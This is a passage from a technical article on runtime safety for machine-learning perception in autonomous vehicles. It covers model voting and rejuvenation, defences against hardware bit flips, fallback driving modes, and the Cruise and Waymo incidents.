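| Gao and colleagues | Images that two or more models got wrong | At least 134 | About 19 |

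The 64 images are 2.5% of the 2019 test set, so the 2% in the worked example is realistic for networks of this kind. Wen and colleagues got their 37% by averaging the figures for the three pairs of models, each calculated as a share of the less accurate model's errors.

The last row follows because the majority vote was wrong on 134 images, and it can only be wrong when at least two models are. EfficientNetB0 alone was wrong on 118 images, so the vote did worse than its best member and had a slightly negative safety gain. The voting rule contributed because it used AlexNet's output whenever all three models disagreed, and AlexNet was the least accurate of them.

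The results are good evidence that vision models share far more errors than they would by chance. But these are small classifiers on a fairly easy task, so the size of the effect could differ for modern detectors on the road.

### Which differences between models help

Changing the architecture alone does not seem to be enough to make models' errors independent. In both 2025 experiments, the three models had different architectures but trained on the same images, and they made about seven times as many shared errors as independent models would.

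An inaccurate model can still be useful in a vote if its errors are different from the other models' errors. In the 2019 experiment, the two better networks were both wrong on 96 images. The third network made the most errors overall, but it got 32 of those 96 right, including the only two stop signs that the other networks both got wrong.

Training the models on different data should help when the shared fault is a gap in the data. In the winter-coat case, a detector trained on winter footage might find the pedestrian that the others miss. Neither of the 2025 experiments varied the training data or the training method separately, so they don't show how much varying either one would help.

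In a test reported in his keynote, Machida paired two classifiers of handwritten digits with original and noisy images in six ways, and the system answered only when both outputs agreed. The worst pairing gave about 2.5 times as many wrong answers as the best. To choose a pairing, a designer can measure *α*, the probability that a second model also misclassifies an image that the first misclassifies, and *β*, the probability that a model that misclassifies one image of a scene also misclassifies a second. If the first model's error rate is *p*, the system's error rate is at most *αp* with two models and one image, and at most *βp* with one model and two images. Machida considers two models with two images the best choice in realistic conditions.

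Altering a foggy image cannot reveal what the fog has hidden, so the second input has to come from a different type of sensor, such as radar. But Ferreira and colleagues note that a backup sensor does not help with familiar objects in an unfamiliar state, such as an overturned truck. Using another type of sensor is therefore most useful for glare or fog, while using other training data is most useful for unusual objects. Changing only the architecture looks like the weakest option.

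Models with different names can also be less independent than they appear. *ROSE-Drive* (2026), which describes a run-time system for self-driving software, used the driving models AutoMoT, TransFuser++ and BridgeDrive. All three base their perception on the TransFuser family of networks, and AutoMoT reuses the features that a trained TransFuser++ network computes. The system was not designed as a vote, but a designer who had these models vote could easily overestimate their independence.

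### Two models that can abstain, or three that vote

Wen and colleagues use simple voting rules. With three models running, at least two must agree. With two, both must agree, or the system skips the decision. With only one, the system uses that model's answer. They define reliability as the probability of not giving a wrong output, so a skipped decision counts as a success.

They found two models more reliable than three by this measure. In their traffic-sign experiment, the average error rate *p* was 6.3% and the overlap *α* was 0.37, so two models agree on a wrong answer for at most *αp* = 2.3% of images. The measure does not count the loss of availability when the models disagree, which happens on about 8% of images.

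Their result for three models looks too good. They report a reliability of 98.9%, which means an error rate of 1.1%, about the same as for three independent models. Yet earlier in the paper they quote a standard formula for three models with shared errors:

*F* = 3*αp*(1 − *α*) + *α*²*p*

Here the first term is the probability that exactly two models are wrong, and the second is the probability that all three are. With their figures, *F* is 5.3%. The formula they used to get their result has an extra factor of *p* in the first term, apparently by mistake. Their published figures imply that three damaged models are more reliable (92.7%) than two healthy models and a damaged one (88.2%), which makes little sense. With the standard formula, three damaged models are 79.9% reliable.

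Voting among three healthy models would then reduce the error rate only from 6.3% to 5.3%. This estimate is cautious because it counts every case with two wrong models as an error, although the voter would give no output if those two chose different signs. The correction strengthens the conclusion that two models can beat three, as long as the system can safely skip a decision.

Older systems with two programs had a safe response to disagreement that was simpler than any available to a moving car. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected after a set delay, and the crew could land without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red.

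### Giving some models more weight

A vote can also account for how good each model is and how dangerous its mistakes are. Gao and colleagues gave each misreading a severity score. Reading a 30 sign as an 80 scored 10, minor confusions scored 1, and harmless ones scored 0. Each model's weight was inversely proportional to its total risk, which gave EfficientNetB0 57% of the weight. The other two models could therefore never outvote it in a simple weighted vote.

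Soft voting avoids this by adding up the models' scores for each possible sign, so two confident models can outweigh a less confident one. Weighted soft voting was right on 98.40% of images, compared with 98.13% for EfficientNetB0 alone and 97.88% for the majority vote. It also reduced dangerous misreadings from 17 to 11. The improvement is small for three times as many models, and it depends on confidence scores, which can be high even when a model is wrong.

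### Three detectors in a simulated car

In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2024) tested voting among three sizes of the YOLOv5 detector in a car in the CARLA simulator. The car followed another vehicle along a single lane. The researchers damaged some detectors by replacing internal weights with random values, as a memory fault or an attacker might. They ran each combination ten times.

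| Detectors in use | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 of 10 |
| One damaged | 9 of 10 |
| Two healthy | 0 of 10 |
| One healthy, one damaged | 6 or 7 of 10, depending on the detectors |
| Two damaged | 9 of 10 |
| Three healthy | 0 of 10 |
| Two healthy, one damaged | 0 of 10 |
| One healthy, two damaged | 5 or 7 of 10, depending on the detectors |
| Three damaged | 8 of 10 |

Two healthy detectors reliably outvoted a damaged one. But a single healthy detector never caused a collision either, so the experiment can't show whether voting corrects the ordinary mistakes of undamaged models. Three versions of YOLOv5 may well make the same mistakes, which voting would not correct.

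The car with one healthy and one damaged detector crashed in most runs, even though comparing the two can reveal the problem. When the detectors disagreed, the voter gave no output and the car kept its previous speed and steering, which was often the wrong response with a vehicle close ahead. Braking might have prevented many of these collisions but also caused unnecessary stops. Wen and colleagues later noted that safety-critical systems usually limit how many decisions in a row they may skip.

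### Deciding whether two boxes agree

Two classifiers agree if they choose the same label. Detectors also draw boxes, and two good detectors almost never draw exactly the same box. In the CARLA study, two boxes matched if they had the same label and the area they shared was more than 80% of the area they covered together.

This is a strict test for small objects. If two boxes of equal size are offset sideways by an eighth of their width, the overlap is 0.875/1.125, or 78%, so they don't match. For a distant pedestrian 16 pixels wide, an offset of two pixels is enough to prevent a match. The voter could then discard a person whom every detector had found. A looser threshold would avoid this but might match boxes around two different people standing close together.

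Agreement can also be partial. Suppose three detectors draw boxes of the same size, each shifted sideways from the last by 8% of its width. The middle box matches both of the others (85% overlap), but the outer two don't match each other (72%). The designer has to decide whether this counts as agreement, and whether to output the middle box, an average, or a larger box that covers all three. Detectors may also disagree about the number of objects, for example when one draws a single box around two pedestrians.

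A majority vote can also delete a correct detection, as when one detector finds a pedestrian and the other two miss them. For emergency braking, it may be safer to act when any detector reports an obstacle. If each detector independently missed 5% of pedestrians and falsely reported an obstacle in 1% of empty scenes, this rule would miss only about 0.01% of pedestrians, but it would brake in about 3% of empty scenes. As with majority voting, errors that the detectors share would raise the percentage of pedestrians missed.

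Running more models also takes computing power and time. Suppose each of three detectors needs 40 milliseconds. Voting can start after about 40 milliseconds if they run on three processors, but only after 120 milliseconds if they share one. In that extra 80 milliseconds, a car at 29 m/s travels another 2.3 metres. Wen and colleagues did not measure this overhead, but they suggest reducing it by running fewer detectors at times, processing fewer frames per second, or giving one model varied inputs.

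### Reloading models while the car drives

A vote among three models fails once two of them are damaged. *Enhancing the Reliability of Perception Systems using N-version Programming and Rejuvenation* (Rodrigues de Mendonça Neto, Machida and Volp, 2023) therefore proposes combining voting with rejuvenation, which means reloading a clean copy of a model from protected memory. The system reloads any model that stops responding. It also reloads models at regular intervals, because a damaged model may keep producing plausible but wrong outputs.

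Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in CARLA on eight routes, with five runs of about 30 seconds on each. To fit faults into such short runs, they damaged a model after 8 seconds on average and made a damaged model stop responding after 16 more. The system reloaded one model every 3 seconds. Each reload took about half a second, during which the other two models had to agree.

Without reloading, the car crashed in 33 of 40 runs. With it, there were no crashes in 40 runs, a result that is still compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 7%. On one route, the researchers also tried longer intervals:

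| Interval between reloads | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0 of 5 |
| 5 seconds | 1 of 5 |
| 7 seconds | 2 of 5 |
| 9 seconds | 3 of 5 |

The trend makes sense, although five runs per interval are too few to give precise rates. Frequent reloading also means that the system often runs with only two of its three models. At an interval of 3 seconds, one is missing about a sixth of the time. In a real car, damage should be much rarer. In their mathematical model of the system, Wen and colleagues assumed that a model would run for an average of 25 minutes before being damaged, and they reloaded one model every five minutes. At that rate, reloading would take up very little time.

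The simulation may have made reloading look more effective than it would be in practice. The simulated system chose a damaged model to reload with a probability of two-thirds. If only one of three models is damaged, a random choice finds it just a third of the time, and a real system would have no basis for a better choice unless it recorded which model had been outvoted. Wen and colleagues also assumed that the voter and the reloading mechanism never fail. They argue that both are simple enough to verify formally or build in hardware.

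The researchers did not test reloading with only one model in CARLA, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required three models. In their mathematical model, a single reloaded model was more reliable (92.0%) than three models without regular reloading (90.3%). The apparent mistake in the three-model formula makes the 90.3% figure too high, so the true difference would be larger.

Reloading a clean copy of the model removes corrupted weights and can remove an intruder's changes, but it does not fix a gap in the training data, because the clean copy was trained on the same data. Wen and colleagues suggest loading a different model each time, which would help only if the new model made different mistakes.

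### Replacing a wrong output or rejecting it

Designers can also let one model drive the car and use the others only as a monitor to detect errors. The monitor rejects the driving model's output if any of the other models disagrees. In the example with 2% shared errors, this gives a safety gain of 0.030, a residual hazard of 0.020 and an availability cost of 0.057. A majority vote among the same models removes almost as much hazard, with a safety gain of 0.027 and a residual hazard of 0.023, and has no availability cost because it always gives the car an answer.

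That favours voting when an interruption is itself dangerous, as it is for a drone that must choose a landing place. But the comparison assumes three equally good models and only two possible answers. If one model is clearly better, the others may outvote it when it is right, as probably happened in the majority vote on traffic signs.

Voting cannot help when none of the models has a category for an object, and their agreement on a wrong label makes it look more trustworthy. A monitor that flags the object as unfamiliar can trigger braking without identifying it, provided the monitor does not fail on the same objects as the models.

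## Hardware bit flips and limits on neuron values

Wen and colleagues tested voting and reloading on detectors in which they had replaced some weights with random values. A real hardware fault can be as small as one bit. A computer stores each of a network's numbers as a row of bits, so if one bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, the network calculates with a wrong number, even though nothing is wrong with its training, its software or the camera image.

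*Single-Event Upsets in 3D Gaussian Splatting Rendering* (2026) names atmospheric neutrons as the main cause of bit flips at ground level, and notes that aircraft encounter more of them. Radioactive impurities in the chip, heat and low supply voltage can also flip bits. These flips are transient, meaning the circuit still works and the error disappears when the computer next overwrites the number. Ageing and manufacturing defects can damage a circuit permanently, so it keeps producing errors.

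A transient bit flip can have a longer effect in a weight than in an activation. The network recomputes its activations for every image, so a flipped activation usually affects only one image, and a single missed frame is normally harmless. But the weights stay in memory for the whole journey, and a flipped weight can distort the results for every image until the system reloads the model.

### Why most flips do nothing

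A common format for a network's numbers has 32 bits: one for the sign *s*, eight for the exponent *E* and 23 for the fraction *F*. For ordinary numbers, the value is:

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *F*)

For the number 0.5, *s* and *F* are 0 and *E* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the highest exponent bit gives 11111110, which is 254, so the value becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Other flips in the same number do much less:

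| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | About 2.7 × 10^−20, effectively zero |
| Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10^38 |

A network adds up thousands of products, so changing one weight from 0.5 to 0.75, or even to zero, barely affects the result. But a weight of 10^38 dominates the sum, and later layers pass the huge result on.

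In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of bit flips by fault injection, deliberately flipping random bits in three image classifiers. A single flip in a weight made a correct answer wrong in about 2% of cases, and over 99% of these harmful flips were in the highest exponent bit. Only one flip in 32 hits that bit, so well over half of the flips that hit it made the answer wrong.

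### Recording and enforcing a normal range

Activation range supervision works because the most harmful bit flips produce very large values. Before deployment, engineers run the fault-free network on ordinary images and record the lowest and highest value in each layer. They then add a check after selected layers. During operation, if a value falls outside the recorded range, the check either clips it to the nearest limit or sets it to zero, and the network continues with the new value.

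Suppose a layer's values normally lie between 0 and 10, and a bit flip turns a 2 into 10^38. Clipping changes the corrupted value to 10, and zeroing changes it to 0. Both leave some error, but it is usually small enough for the network to give the right answer.

Checking values after more of a network's layers can stop an error before it spreads. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes a layer with an upper limit of 10, followed by a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small area. A fault in the pooling step turns a 2 into 1,026. If the next check comes only after a later layer with a limit of 1,000, the error spreads to many values, and the check clips each of them to 1,000. Engineers can prevent this by also applying the limit of 10 after pooling, because pooling cannot produce a value larger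 than its inputs.

### The founding experiments

Chen and colleagues tested their method, Ranger, on six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car from camera images. They assumed that error-correcting codes protected the memory, so in each run they flipped one random bit in the result of a calculation. They left out the final layer, where clipping does not help.

| Networks | Flips that caused a failure, without Ranger | With Ranger |
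|---|---|---|
| Six classifiers, average | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| Comma.ai steering network | 24.98% | 0.49% |
| Nvidia Dave steering network | 20.42% | 7.35% |

A classifier failed if its answer became wrong. A steering network failed if its angle was off by more than a threshold, and the table averages results over thresholds of 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees. Dave did worse partly because its last step converts a number into an angle in radians, and a small error before that step can change the angle a lot. Chen and colleagues also report that the steering networks' average failure rate fell from 23.76% to 2.49%, but this figure appears to use a version of Dave they retrained to work in degrees.

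Ranger added 0.53% to the number of calculations, and the measured running time rose by about 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds. None of the networks became less accurate without faults. Tighter limits protect better against these rare faults, but they can make a network slightly less accurate the rest of the time. When limits on the retrained Dave covered only 99.9% of the recorded values, the share of flips that caused steering errors above 120 degrees fell from 2.23% to 0.27%, but the average steering error without any fault rose from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees.

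These percentages apply once a flip has happened, so the hazard also depends on how often flips occur. If a computer had one such flip every 10,000 hours, then at the classifiers' average rates a wrong output would occur about every 67,000 hours without Ranger and every 2.3 million hours with it. Chen and colleagues cite a limit from the car-safety standard ISO 26262 of ten failures per billion hours, or one per 100 million. Clipping alone would not meet that limit if every wrong output counted as a failure, although a single wrong output seldom causes an accident.

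Geissler and colleagues also tested flips in the weights and compared clipping with zeroing. Ten flips in the sign and exponent bits of the weights made at least half of the answers wrong. Zeroing reduced the share of wrong answers to about 1% or less, while clipping was much less effective for two of the three networks. Chen and colleagues had rejected zeroing because, in a very small test, it made one classifier wrong on three of five images.

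Zeroing may have done better here because of the type of fault. A flipped weight can corrupt a whole feature map, the grid of values showing where a feature appears in the image. Clipping sets all the corrupted values to the maximum, as if the feature were everywhere, whereas zeroing removes them.

On traffic-camera images, the most common dangerous mistake after a weight flip was to classify a pedestrian as a car. Zeroing prevented over 99% of these mistakes.

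### Transformers and driving networks

Many newer vision models are transformers. Their attention layers combine information from across the whole image, so one wrong value can affect every part of the image. Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues showed in *Global Clipper* (2024) that a single bit flip can make a transformer-based detector report "ghost" objects, and that limits designed for older networks do not remove them all. Those limits apply only after activation functions, but errors can also enter through the linear layers inside the attention blocks.

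Syed and colleagues flipped bits in the detector DINO-DETR and found that, without protection, up to about 6% of its detections were wrong. When they added limits to the linear layers, wrong detections fell to nearly zero for flipped activations and below 3% for flipped weights. They flipped only sign and exponent bits, so a flip in a randomly chosen bit would do harm less often.

Two experiments from 2026 traced the effects of bit flips through to the vehicle. In *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) flipped, one at a time, the top bit of each of the more than seven million weights in YOLOP, a network that finds lane lines, drivable road and other road users. Only about 0.2% to 0.9% of the flips could seriously disturb lane keeping. The largest error in the position of the lane centre was 4 centimetres on a straight road, 50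 centimetres on a bend, and 1.3 metres when another vehicle moved across the lane markings.

Flips in 19 of the layers did not affect the lane position. But Hegde and colleagues explain that some of these layers are mainly used for the network's other tasks, including object detection. Flips in those layers might still make the car miss a pedestrian, and the experiment did not measure this.

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits at a time in the neural network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, running in the CARLA simulator. They searched for the bits that would most affect acceleration or steering, and flipped them when the car was close to another vehicle or a lane boundary. The car had an accident in 85.5% of 400 one-minute runs, but had none when the bits were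 flipped in randomly chosen weights.

This shows what an attacker who can choose the bits might achieve, not that random flips are harmless. Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits in the random runs, but their search could also choose exponent bits, which do far more damage when flipped.

### Wrong values that look normal

Range supervision misses any error that stays within the recorded limits. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre graphics processor. About 51% of the corrupted values were zeros, and only 1% were infinite or invalid numbers. Among the rest, the exponent bits changed least often.

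A zero is a normal value in most layers, so a range check accepts it. In tests of basic calculations on a data-centre chip, Tung and colleagues found that a single defect in the control circuits often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one processing unit. A detector running on a processor with this defect could lose much of the information about an image without any value going out of range. The tests do not show how often this would happen in a car, but they suggest that flipping one bit at a time imitates permanent damage poorly.

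Small number formats cause a similar problem. To save time and energy, developers often convert a network to 8-bit integers, which can represent only 256 different values. In the 8-bit models tested in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), Ranger's limits were the same as the lowest and highest values the format allowed. Almost no wrong value could fall outside them, so the checks caught almost no errors. Chen and colleagues had expected Ranger to remain effective with such formats.

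### Error-correcting memory, checksums and repeated runs

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each group of bits. The standard version can correct one flipped bit per group and detect, but not correct, two. When it detects two, the system could reload the weights from a clean copy. Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers* that the check bits add 12.5% more memory for groups of 64 bits and 7% for groups of 128.

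In tests of two small vision transformers, each with about 182 million bits of weights, fewer than six bit flips sharply reduced accuracy when the models had no protection. With error correction, the models remained accurate with up to one flip per 100,000 bits, or about 1,800 flips in all.

A simpler method of theirs did even better. It copies each weight's highest exponent bit into the two lowest fraction bits, which hardly affect the value, and takes a majority vote among the three bits before the network runs. This needs no extra memory.

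Neither method protects the calculation itself. Ahmadilivani and colleagues report that error correction reduced silent errors in neutron-beam tests on graphics processors but did not eliminate them, partly because neutrons also hit the circuits that schedule the work.

Checksums can detect errors in matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in a vision transformer. If *C* = *AB*, the column sums of *C* must equal the column sums of *A* multiplied by *B*. For example, if *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the column sums of *A* are (4, 6), and multiplying them by *B* gives (62, 72). The correct *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), whose columns add up to 62 and 72. If a fault changes the 50 to 58, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, which reveals the error. A similar check on the rows shows which number in the column is wrong.

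Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps and the check takes about *n*², so the check adds proportionally less computation as the matrices grow. But if a bit in a weight flips before the computer calculates the checksum, both sides of the check contain the same error and match. To detect this, engineers have to store checksums of the correct weights in advance.

Checksums also don't cover the steps between multiplications. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* that two of these steps, softmax and the GELU activation function, were more fragile than the multiplications.

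Running the whole network twice and comparing the outputs checks every step, but takes twice as long. Chen and colleagues give the example of a detector that needs 25.5 milliseconds per image in a car that must process an image every 33 milliseconds. Two runs would take 51 milliseconds, which exceeds the limit. A permanently damaged processor may also make the same error both times, and the comparison would then miss it.

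Running two processors in parallel avoids both problems, at twice the hardware cost. Comparing their outputs can reveal an error but not which processor is right, so correcting the error requires a third processor. *Argus* (2025) mentions that Waymo uses redundant hardware with immediate failover. This keeps the car running when a computer stops working, but if a computer silently gives wrong answers, the system must detect the fault before it can switch to the backup.

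| Method | Faults covered | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Range supervision | Flips that produce abnormally large values | About 0.5% more calculations |
| Error-correcting memory | One flip per group corrected, two detected; stored data only | 7% to 12.5% more memory |
| Checksums | Errors in matrix products | Under 8% for one method that covers convolution layers |
| Two runs on one processor | Transient errors in the calculation | Twice the time |
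| Two processors | Transient and permanent errors in either one, detected but not corrected | Twice the hardware |
| Three processors | The same errors, corrected by majority vote | Three times the hardware |

The low-overhead methods complement one another because error-correcting memory protects the weights, while range limits and checksums protect the calculation. Duplicated processors are easier to justify where permanent faults matter or where the network uses 8-bit numbers.

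### Repairing a value instead of rejecting the image

A monitor could use the same range check to reject the image. Chen and colleagues report that an earlier detector, which treated unusually large values as a sign of a fault, had a false-positive rate of over 30%. It also had to rerun the program to get a correct output.

Clipping makes such false alarms nearly harmless. In one fault-free classifier, normal values exceeded the limits for 5 of 50,000 images. A monitor that rejects images with out-of-range values would have discarded those 5, while clipping left the classifier's accuracy unchanged. The difference is greater after a weight flip, which can push values out of range on one image after another. Rejecting them all could leave the car without perception until the model had reloaded, whereas clipping still gives the car an answer for every image, and these answers are usually correct.

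Clipping can also hide a fault that needs attention. Designers can avoid this by recording each correction and reloading the weights if corrections become frequent.

These methods check only whether the computer is running the model correctly. A detector that was never trained on winter clothing can miss the pedestrian in the padded coat even when the computer has no faults. The activations can stay within their normal ranges, the weights' checksums match, and a second processor running the same model also misses the pedestrian. The box-abstraction monitor in the runway experiment also set limits on activations, but it was meant to catch the model's own errors.

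## Degraded driving modes and remote help after an alarm

Clipping an out-of-range value lets a network keep running. If the network itself is wrong, as with the pedestrian in the padded coat, a monitor can usually only reject the output, so the vehicle needs a recovery action.

Engineers classify these actions by how much of the task the system continues to perform. A fail-safe system stops its task and moves to a safe state, as the taxiing aircraft does when it halts. A fail-degraded system continues with less capability, for example at a lower speed. A fail-operational system continues the whole task despite the fault, as when two healthy detectors outvote a damaged one.

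How much a car must handle by itself after an alarm depends on the driver's role. The standard SAE J3016 defines levels of automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the driver supervises constantly, and at Level 3 the driver must be ready to take over. From Level 4 the car must reach a safe state by itself, for example by pulling over. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) therefore treats fail-safe behaviour as the goal for driver assistance and fail-operational behaviour as the goal from Level 3 upwards.

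### Matching the recovery to the fault

| Recovery action | Faults it suits | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a simpler controller | Any error in the network, if the controller does not rely on it | Hard to build for complex driving |
| Repair the image | Haze, water drops, dead pixels | Cannot recover what the damage hid |
| Use another sensor | A broken or blinded sensor | Does not help with familiar objects in an unfamiliar state |
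| Use a coarser label | Confusion between similar classes | Does not help if the model missed the object |
| Slow down | Poor visibility, uncertain distances | Delays the trip and may surprise traffic behind |
| Stop | Errors with no better answer available | Can block the road or cause a crash |
| Ask a person | Unusual situations that leave time for an answer | Needs attention, time and often a network connection |

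Ferreira and colleagues point out that switching to another controller, in principle the simplest action, is difficult for a car because few controllers can interpret a street without machine learning. Many designs therefore hand control to the driver or apply the brakes. A handover is hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction, and emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway.

Image repair software can fill in a damaged patch with plausible pixels, but if the patch hid a pedestrian, the most plausible filling may be empty road. The method is therefore better suited to damage that degrades the image than to damage that removes part of it.

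Ferreira and colleagues suggest using a coarser label, though this is not an established technique. If a model cannot distinguish a car from a truck, the system could output "vehicle", which is often enough to decide whether to brake.

No single action is safe in every situation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes for example that stopping immediately can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

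### Two monitors and a backup without machine learning

The Connected Dependability Cage, developed at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, arranges several recovery actions in a hierarchy. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes the April 2026 version, which focuses on perception.

Several neural networks run in parallel, and each produces a list of objects with their types and positions. A function monitor compares the lists only within a safe zone around the car, which software calculates from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. Without this restriction, the monitor would raise many needless alarms, because a LiDAR can detect distant objects beyond a camera's range.

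Inside the zone, the monitor compares each object's type, distance and box size across the lists. If the differences exceed the thresholds from the hazard analysis, the monitor raises an alarm. A voter then excludes the network that disagrees with the majority, and the car continues with the others.

An anomaly monitor uses networks such as autoencoders to check whether the scene resembles the training data. It should react to unknown objects and to familiar ones behaving strangely, such as a cyclist doing a wheelie. When it raises an alarm, the car switches to a backup perception system that groups LiDAR points by distance and fits a simple shape to each group, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian. The car can then continue under restrictions or come to a controlled stop.

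The two monitors cover different errors. The anomaly monitor detects out-of-distribution inputs, so it misses errors on familiar scenes. The function monitor can catch those errors as long as the networks don't make the same ones.

Either alarm also starts a recording for retraining. The project's test car generates about 33 GB of sensor data per kilometre, so selecting what to keep is useful. Errors that neither monitor detects don't start a recording, so developers have to find them some other way.

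### Five driving modes and a remote command centre

The 2026 design leaves the choice of driving mode for later work, but the 2023 version by Aniculaesei and colleagues specifies it for a delivery van that follows a postal worker on a round.

| Mode | What the van does | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | Drives itself with a large safe zone | The system |
| Limited autonomous | Drives itself more slowly with a smaller safe zone | The system and a safety driver |
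| Remote manual | Follows a remote safety driver's commands | The safety driver |
| In-place manual | Follows a safety driver on board | The safety driver |
| Emergency stop | Brakes | The safety driver |

This version checks that LiDAR detects no obstacle in the safe zone and that the camera image is sharp enough to use. If either check fails, the van makes an emergency stop and does not resume until a safety driver selects another mode. The driver may be in a remote command centre with the van's camera images and LiDAR data.

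If the road narrows and a wall enters the safe zone, the van stops, and the remote driver examines the scene and selects limited autonomous mode. This mode halves the speed, which cuts the braking distance to a quarter, so the van needs less free space and can pass. If children run into the road, the remote driver waits until they have gone and then restores full autonomy. If leaves cover the camera, the remote driver cannot remove them and asks the postal worker to do it.

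One command centre can supervise several vehicles. But after every emergency stop, the vehicle waits for a person to respond, so every false alarm also takes up that person's attention.

### What the tests of the cage covered

Aniculaesei and colleagues tried parts of this delivery scenario with a model car, then tested a full-size van on a track. The van drove towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h. After the researchers adjusted the safe zone, the van stopped at least a metre short of the obstacle and completed several laps without a needless stop. The van did not run the full delivery scenario on the track, and the tests did not include moving obstacles.

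For the 2026 version, Aslam and colleagues equipped a Volkswagen ID.3 and tested each monitor separately in a car park. To test the function monitor, they put a box in the road with a picture of a car on it. The camera network classified the box as a truck, while the LiDAR network did not assign it to any vehicle class. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop.

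With only two networks, the monitor could not determine which one to exclude. The box was a real obstacle, so stopping was sensible whichever network classified it correctly. A roadside poster would be a harder test, because the same disagreement could make the car stop unnecessarily.

The researchers tested the anomaly monitor by having a person lie in the car's path. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, and the car stopped and recorded the scene. After the researchers retrained the network on this recording, the network recognized the person, so the monitor raised no alarm and triggered no emergency stop. This is an improvement only if the normal driving software then brakes for the person, and Aslam and colleagues do not report whether it did. Repeating one scene is also weak evidence that the network would recognize other people lying in other places.

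Both alarms ended in an emergency stop, which is fail-safe by the usual definition, although Aslam and colleagues call it part of a "fail-operational response". They say they have not yet validated the switch to the LiDAR backup, which would keep the car moving. The person on the ground would be a hard case for that switch, since a backup that models pedestrians as upright cylinders might not recognize someone lying flat.

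The tests were qualitative, so they don't measure the safety gain, the residual hazard or the loss of availability. They show that each monitor can trigger a stop in a staged scene, but not how often it would do so in ordinary traffic.

### A fallback that keeps the car safe but fails the trip

Continuing to drive is not enough if the car ends up in the wrong place. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car with faulty route commands, which made it skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or use up its travel budget. These are planning faults rather than perception faults, but the car uses a familiar fallback, keeping its lane and slowing down.

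Without a monitor, the car completed 44% of 108 runs. A simplex design that checked only for immediate driving danger also completed 44%, because a car can skip a checkpoint without coming near a collision. A monitor that checked the current state of the mission detected some violations and triggered the fallback about 30 times per run, but the success rate stayed at 44% because it often intervened too late to save the mission.

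Tsai and Hariri's own monitor predicts where each command would lead and rejects any that would make the mission impossible. It raised the success rate to 73% with only about five fallbacks per run. The timing of alarms mattered more than their number, because the fallback was useful only while the car could still complete the mission.

### The Cruise car that pulled forward

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which also hit her. According to Cruise, its software classified the collision as a side impact rather than a frontal one, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her. She survived with injuries.

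Cruise published an investigation that included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to the summary in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the system failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position, so the car moved on instead of making an emergency stop.

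A recovery action that depends on perception can fail when perception fails. Pulling over is often a sensible response to a minor side collision because it clears the lane, but it is one of the worst things a car can do when a person is trapped under it. The software lacked the accurate picture of the scene it needed to distinguish these situations.

Requiring the car to stay stopped after hitting anything until a person has checked would probably have prevented the dragging. But it would also leave cars standing in traffic after trivial contacts, waiting for remote help.

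### Waymo's cars and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm its plan.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It acknowledges that the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and that the backlog delayed responses and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

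San Francisco supervisors questioned Waymo in March 2026. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections while waiting for instructions. That is fewer than one for every 100 dark signals crossed, though more cars may have stalled without anyone reporting it. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) notes that Waymo had earlier refused to tell California's regulator the total, calling it a trade secret.

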